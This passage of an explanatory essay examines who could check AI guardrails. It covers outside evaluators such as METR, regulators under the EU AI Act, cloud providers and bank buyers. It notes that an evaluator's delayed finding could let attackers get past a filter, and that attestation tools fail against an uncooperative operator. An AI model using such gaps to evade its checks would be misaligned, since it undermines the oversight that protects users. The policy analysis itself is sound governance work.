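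OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which study how AI models behave or work internally. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

These evaluators have the skill to judge a guardrail and, depending on the agreed scope, might have enough access to do so, but they have hardly any power to punish. Anthropic compares METR staff to the examiners inside large banks, but those examiners represent a government agency that can order the bank to change its conduct. METR can only publish what it finds, and it has access because the companies chose to grant it. An evaluator who wants to be invited back may also soften a report without being asked.

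If an evaluator found a serious hole in a filter on a guardrail list but delayed publishing the finding, apps would go on accepting the filter's measurement until they heard about it. The evaluator and the company could agree in advance that the evaluator may withdraw its approval of a measurement at once and publish the reasons later. Apps could then stop accepting the filter before potential attackers learned how to get past it.

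### Regulators

A regulator could turn an evaluator's finding into an order, but the main AI rules do not require the relevant evidence. Ansari examined three sets of rules that identify powerful models by how much computation was used to train them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. An American order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶, and Britain has a voluntary code with comparable benchmarks. None of these thresholds creates a duty that applies when the model answers a user, so none requires a proof for each response. Other rules might, but if a major regulator demanded such proofs, the large vendors would presumably offer them already.

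Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But Ansari cites a criticism that the Act leaves private companies to define important risks. That could include deciding which filter is good enough.

It is unclear whether any regulator employs enough people to review guardrails. Suppose a regulator had to approve 200 of them, each updated monthly, and each review took one person a week. That would be 2,400 weeks of work a year, which would require about 53 full-time reviewers. Reviewing only the changed lines would take less time.

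Regulators could also work through cloud companies. Ansari describes proposals for these companies to keep records, verify what their customers run and enforce the rules. They already own the hardware that produces attestations, and they could refuse to host a bot that no longer runs its guardrail. But Ansari warns that the available tools are adequate only if the organisation running the model cooperates, and that none would work against a government determined to evade them. Developers can also run openly available models on their own machines, where cloud companies can't monitor them.

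### Companies that buy AI services

A bank that licenses a chatbot for its customers may have the best reason of anyone to check it, because the bank could be held liable for what the chatbot tells them. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. A bank could owe far more if its chatbot gave wrong investment advice.

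A large buyer can also afford to check. If a thorough review of a guardrail cost $50,000, that would be more than twice the investor's savings, but only 50 cents per customer for a bank with 100,000 customers. The bank's software could then test the proof on every reply, and its staff would have to repeat the review only when the measurement changed.

The bank's contract could require the developer to run a particular version of the guardrail, give notice before changing it and pay compensation if a proof is missing or invalid. Stored attestations would then be evidence in a dispute. *Attestable Audits* gives the example of a self-driving car's operator proving in court, after an accident, that the model driving the car had passed its audit. The developer could use the same kind of evidence if the bank unfairly blamed the guardrail.

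Business customers already get assurances that consumers do not. EY's report on Apple lists business customers among its intended readers, and OpenAI and Cohere both designed their new privacy services for businesses. But a company checks for its own purposes. A bank worried about lawsuits might choose a filter that refuses any question about investments, which would protect the bank more than its customers.

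Other users would benefit from the bank's review only if they got the same product. The argument that a careful minority protects everyone assumes that sellers cannot tell careful customers from careless ones, but a developer knows which customer is a bank. It could sell the bank a strong guardrail and give the public a weak one. If the bank published the measurements it accepts, others could detect the difference. Telegram could then add those measurements to its own list, and the investor would benefit from a review they could not have afforded.
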